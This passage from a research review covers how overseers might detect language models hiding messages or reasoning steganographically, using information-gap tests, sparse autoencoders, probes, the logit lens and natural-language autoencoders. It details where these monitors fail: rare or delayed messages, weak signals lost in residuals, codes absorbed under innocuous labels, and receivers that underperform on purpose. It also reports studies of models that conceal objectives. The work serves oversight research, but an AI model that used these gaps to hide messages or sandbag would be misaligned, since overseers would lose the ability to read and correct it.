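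Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap disappears with more capable sentinels, the text was probably just difficult. If it persists even with very capable ones, a code is more likely. This works less well for a developer's most advanced model, which is the one the developer would most want to test, because there may be no trusted model as capable.

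The overseer could instead choose people as the sentinel. The gap would then measure how much useful information people can't get from the text, which is close to what the overseer needs to know. But it would also count legitimate reasoning that is too advanced for them to follow.

### Choosing a task on which the secret pays

The gap is zero if the hidden content doesn't help with the task the overseer has chosen. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this with ROT-13, which changes letters but leaves digits alone. They inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning and then encoded it. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were still readable, but it rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning contained such a remark.

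An overseer therefore needs some idea of what a model might hide, and questions about it with known answers. The researchers suggest a set of tasks, one for each serious threat. They also mention tests that don't require specifying a threat, such as having both agents fill in missing parts of the text, but haven't developed these yet.

The test can also miss messages with delayed effects. If a message tells an agent to do something next month, the agent's behaviour today may not change at all. Rare messages can be missed as well, because the gap is an average over many texts. Suppose one text in 100 contains a hidden message that gives the receiver a 40-point advantage, and the rest are ordinary. The average gap is then 0.4 points. With 1,000 texts, sampling error alone is one or two points, so the overseer would need something like 100,000 texts to notice the gap.

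### Getting the receiver to cooperate

The overseer also has to run the receiver with and without the text, somewhere its responses can do no damage. This is straightforward for a chain of thought if the developer owns the model, but usually impossible for a message to an agent that another company runs. Without the receiver, the overseer can measure only the sentinel's gain. If that gain is 10 points, the overseer can't tell whether the receiver would have gained 10 or 40.

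One substitute is to look for a link between past messages and the private information behind them, as Dineen and colleagues did after their games. Finding a link would be good evidence of a channel, but failing to find one might only mean that there were too few examples.

Even a receiver that the overseer controls might hide its advantage by underperforming on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that hiding it is harder in this test than in most. In the earlier example, the receiver would have to lower its accuracy from 90% to about 60% to match the sentinel. If it dropped to 45%, it would do worse with the text than without it, which would look suspicious. The receiver can't know the right level without knowing how capable the sentinel is, so the overseer can keep that secret or use several sentinels. The argument is plausible, but the experiments did not include a receiver that tried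 to fool the test.

### Testing a model's ability instead of its text

A zero gap rules out hidden reasoning in a set of texts on a particular task, but the same model might still hide its reasoning elsewhere. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani, Schulz and two others, 4 December 2026) proposes a way to test whether a model can hide its reasoning at all. The test would use transfer learning, in which training on one task affects how well a model does on another.

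If a reliable test of this kind showed that a model can't reason steganographically, the overseer wouldn't have to guess which secret the model might be hiding or find an equally capable sentinel, as they would to measure the gap. Schulz and colleagues found that skill at messaging and encoded reasoning isn't enough for steganographic reasoning, so the test would have to measure the two skills in combination, not separately. It would also have to cover more than one kind of cover text.

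## Whether sparse dictionaries and other readers of activations could find a channel

Before a model can write "church" to mean that a lamp is on, its activations must represent that the lamp is on. An overseer with access to the activations could look for that information there, without decoding the text. A probe can find it if the overseer knows what to look for, as in the collusion experiments. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help an overseer who doesn't know, because it produces a list of candidate concepts that nobody has to name beforehand.

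Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best suited to discovering unknown concepts. For known concepts, simpler methods tend to do better. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which a classifier based on an SAE did no better than one based on the original activations.

### How an SAE works

An SAE first converts an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry in its dictionary, and then uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

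$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry, so $\hat h$ is a sum of the active entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

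The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few entries. A common alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ strongest entries.

Dictionary entries don't come with meanings. To label an entry, researchers show a language model some texts that activate the entry strongly and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then check the label by having a model use it to predict where the entry will be active. Labeling and checking have to be automated because dictionaries are so large. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever in use, according to Shi and colleagues.

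An SAE can expose a hidden channel only if the hidden value lies along a direction in the activations, is active in the SAE's training data, and gets its own dictionary entry. Someone then has to label that entry correctly and notice it among all the others.

### Curved and rare values

Some concepts don't lie along a single direction. In several models, for example, the days of the week form a circle in activation space. An SAE tends to cover such a shape with many entries, each active on a small part of it. In the shell game, an overseer might still recognise five entries for five cups, but a quantity with hundreds of possible values would be harder to recognise from entries that each cover a small part of its range.

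Rarity is probably a bigger problem. Researchers often train an SAE on about 500 million tokens of text. If a model uses a private code once in every 50 million tokens, the SAE has about ten examples to learn from.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs find rare features by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, two widely used SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The best design recovered 43%. An overseer could make a channel easier to find by training the SAE on the suspect model's messages and reasoning, but this is expensive at scale and helps only if the model uses the channel in that text.

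### A weak signal disappears in the residual

The residual is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $h - \hat h$. Suppose a hidden value adds a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and has 5% of its length. Squared lengths of perpendicular components add up, so the value accounts for

$$0.05^2 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25% of the squared length. An SAE with a residual of 10% could miss this value completely. Learning it would reduce the residual only to 9.75%, and if the value were active at one token in 1,000, the average improvement would be 0.00025%.

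The sparsity penalty can also suppress a weak feature that has its own entry. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the feature has strength $a$. If the SAE gives it strength $z$, the feature's contribution to the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at

$$z = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.5 shrinks to 0.45, while one of strength 0.05 disappears. TopK avoids the shrinkage, but it drops a weak feature whenever $K$ others are stronger.

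In practice, SAEs often leave more than 10% of the variance unexplained. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% unexplained. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues extrapolated from a fitted curve that 18.6% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became.

A small component can still have a large effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of concepts into a part closely tied to the words the model might produce and a remainder. The first part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

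The overseer still has the original activation $h$, which contains the information missing from $z$. A probe trained on $h$ can use all of that information, but the overseer then has to know what to look for.

### One value in many entries, or none

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily give a hidden value its own entry. In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several entries. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the data contains no further concepts to find. They generated data from two clusters, and a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. A hidden value of "on" might therefore be split among several entries that each look like an ordinary topic, such as travel guides or recipes.

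In absorption, a specific entry takes over some of the cases that a more general entry should cover. Shi and colleagues give the example of an entry in Gemma 2 2B for words that start with S, which did not activate on "short" because the entry for "short" already included the first letter.

Absorption could be a particular problem with hidden codes because they tie a hidden value to visible wording. Suppose "church" and "on" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and "on" is active only when the model writes "church". When both are active, separate entries for them have a total strength of 2, while a single entry that points halfway between them can represent both with a strength of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty. Every text that activates this single entry mentions a church, so the entry would probably get the label "churches". This prediction follows from the loss, and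 nobody seems to have tested it on a real code.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different dictionaries, though the overlap can be large. In one test on GPT-2, 94% of the entries in one dictionary had a close match in another that started from different random values. But the entries that don't recur matter more for finding a hidden channel. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these were mostly rare and had weak effects, and an entry for an occasional hidden message would probably be similar.

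An overseer who keeps only the entries that appear in every run might therefore discard the evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries lay mostly in a region of activation space that did recur between runs. Comparing such regions may be better than comparing individual entries, but regions are even harder to label.

### Plausible labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. They generated a label for each of 100 entries per SAE. A language model then used each label to judge whether the words marked in some passages were the ones that activated the entry. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

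The labels may have been right, because a random network processes the same word consistently and its entries mostly responded to one word or a few. Entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, but the score didn't capture this difference. Similarly, the label "churches" could get an excellent score even if the entry also contained the state of the lamp.

SAEs pick up some of what a network has learned. In a model trained on chess games, SAE entries scored 0.48 at identifying facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for a random network. Simple probes on the same model scored 0.98, so the SAE missed a lot of information that was easy to read for anyone who knew what to look for.

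Some entries may not have a fixed meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied entries that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In one text, a pair of these entries in Gemma 2 2B seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered the model towards one entry in such a pair, its writing often shifted to the topic that entry had in the current text. A judge given examples from the same text was unsure which topic the writing matched in at most about 5% of cases, but with examples from other texts it was unsure in 53% to 80%. An entry for a code that changes with the conversation would be similarly hard to label.

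### Audits of models with known secrets

The tests of SAEs closest to this problem involve models that conceal an aim or a fact. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) say that SAEs have successfully uncovered hidden objectives of this kind. An objective that shapes many answers is arguably easier to find than a message that appears once.

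In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret.

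To choose which SAE entries to show the auditor, the researchers multiplied each entry's average strength in the conversation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of tokens on which the entry is normally active. At equal strength, an entry active on one token in 1,000 gets about ten times the weight of one active on half of all tokens.

On ordinary requests, the SAE and the logit lens both improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The logit lens is a simpler method that takes an activation from a middle layer and uses the model's last step to turn it into token probabilities. Its tokens were generally more useful than the SAE's labels. As a check, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original models, which had no secrets, and it gave the auditor little or no help.

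When the auditor asked directly about the secret, both methods still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but it worked much better to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. This needs no access to activations, and it revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in those two settings. No method worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, which leaves nothing for an SAE to find.

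They also found that it takes little to make a test of this kind too easy. In an earlier version, they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The secret-word models' activations were then always biased towards the secret, which made the activation methods look unrealistically good.

Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models that censor political topics, instead of using artificial secrets. These models often give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently contain the information. The team found no evidence that an SAE was effective at extracting it. A few dictionary entries seemed to add something, but most reflected the words in the text.

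Simpler methods worked better. Fine-tuning one model on general examples of honesty, none about the censored topics, raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. Putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt also helped. Asking a model whether its own answer was accurate, while presenting the answer as a different model's, was nearly as reliable as asking an uncensored model.

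These comparisons are discouraging for SAEs, but prompting works only if the model can state its secret. The model in Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, couldn't name the nationality that its summaries reflected. Asking such a model about its code might reveal nothing, in which case a reader of activations would be more useful.

### A test that nobody has published

No one appears to have published a test of an SAE on a language model that hides messages in its own text. In the audits above, the models keep secrets but don't send them in hidden messages.

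Such a test could use existing models. Schulz and colleagues trained models to hide known values in ordinary answers, and Anwar and colleagues trained models with six codes for nationality. Researchers could train an SAE on one of these models and give the dictionary to an auditor who doesn't know the code. The auditor would also need dictionaries from models with harmless fine-tuning, to show how often people find a convincing "code" where there is none. Varying how often the model uses the channel would be especially useful, because the SAE's loss gives the most reason to doubt that the dictionary would capture a rarely used channel.

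### Probes for a planted secret

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* tested probes on a hidden channel in models with 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking answers. The study trained the probes on activations from 1,000 answers, each with a different secret, and trained the same probes on the original models for comparison.

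One set of probes, meant for an overseer who knows the code, predicted each of the 32 hidden bits separately. In the final layer, these probes were usually 95% to 100% accurate on the fine-tuned models and about 60% accurate on the original models. But an overseer who knew the code could decode the text without probes.

Another kind of probe was designed to predict a numerical representation of the secret's letters directly from the activations, without using the code. It also worked better on the fine-tuned models than on the originals, although the gap was smaller. In a harder test, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. This probe still found a difference in every case except the fully fine-tuned Ministral models, while the bit probes detected only three of the eight scrambled cases. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* therefore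 provides good evidence that a channel can leave traces in activations even when its text can't be decoded.

The overseer needs to know in advance what kind of information the model might hide, and needs examples in which that information is known. Probes trained on four-letter secrets may not detect a leaked account balance. The overseer also needs a version of the model from before the suspect training. The secret was in the prompt, so even an honest model's activations contain it to some extent. The overseer has to compare the two versions to see that the fine-tuned model makes more of the secret available late in its computation. Training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can also weaken the monitor.

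### Decoding a cipher without the key

An overseer who can see that a model is reasoning in a code might be able to read its activations instead. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* tests this on the 70-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in ROT-13. The researchers assumed that the overseer had neither the key nor the original model.

They applied the logit lens to the model while it wrote its enciphered reasoning. In the middle to late layers, the most likely token was often the English translation of the word the model was about to write in code. They listed these tokens in order, leaving out repeated and uncertain ones. For a question about the birthplace of the US president in 1905, part of the result was "figure out capital city state where US president". A small language model then turned the fragments into readable paragraphs,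 and a larger one judged their match to the true reasoning to be substantial but incomplete.

This is the most encouraging result for reading encoded reasoning, because the decoder used no examples of the code. But the researchers knew the true reasoning and used it to find that layer 58 gave the best translations and layer 40 gave much worse ones. An overseer who didn't know the true reasoning would have to choose a layer some other way, perhaps by looking for the most coherent English.

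The method also relies on the model still representing its thoughts in terms of English words. That was likely here, because the model had learned the cipher through light fine-tuning on translations of English reasoning. A code that develops through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word. Disguised reasoning poses a different problem. While a model writes a travel guide, the most likely token will usually be the next word of the guide. The hidden value might rank lower, but the overseer would have to know which of the other candidates to take seriously.

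### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. One model, the verbaliser, reads an activation $h$ and writes a short description. A second model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation as $\hat h$ from the description alone. Training rewards both models for a small error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, so the verbaliser learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most.

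*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or even related to what the activation means. The two models could in principle develop a private code, so a tool for finding hidden channels might itself contain one. Developers try to prevent this by first training the verbaliser on readable descriptions and then penalising departures from fluent English. An overseer could check for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and seeing whether the reconstructions get worse.

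Anthropic uses these descriptions to audit its models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the descriptions helped researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that software agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model did better with access to such descriptions than without it.

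Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal something that the model can't or won't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

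*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that, at least for secret words, a verbaliser does more than guess the surrounding text from the activation and comment on that. Researchers gave the same text to models with different secret words, and the verbalisers' descriptions differed accordingly. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the verbalisers had been trained on the original models.

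However, a secret word that the model is hinting at is probably a strong signal. Weak signals are hard to detect, as with an SAE, because training again minimises squared error. If a hidden value accounts for 0.25% of an activation's squared length, describing it perfectly can reduce the error by at most that much. Consistent with this, Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for recognising a book's period or the model's unwritten steps in a mathematics problem.

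A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But picking one of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, which a description of the topic could easily supply. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

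Descriptions often contain false claims too. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding claims that a judge could verify. They added the reward only at the end of training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague. This helps with claims about the visible text, which the judge can check, but a claim about a hidden message needs other evidence.

Describing every token of a long transcript is also expensive. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens saves money, but averaging over 64 tokens shrinks a signal present at only one of them to 1/64 of its length. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made secret words harder to find, but it made invented facts easier to find as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. A hidden value might be present only where the model chooses between "church" and "café", so averaging could easily remove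 it.

The main advantage of a verbaliser over probes is that the overseer doesn't need to know the code or have a particular question in mind. But the verbaliser must be trained for that model or a close relative, and the overseer has to choose which layers and tokens to describe. Someone also has to recognise the important sentence among thousands of descriptions.

If the original model is available, describing how its activations differ from the suspect model's may make a weak signal easier to find. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word this way for most of the models they tested. Suppose the hidden value has 5% of the activation's length and all other changes from fine-tuning add up to another, perpendicular 5%. The value then makes up half of the difference's squared length, but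 only 0.25% of the whole activation's. The method works best when the overseer trusts the version from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. It is less useful if the code developed gradually during the main training, when many other things changed too.
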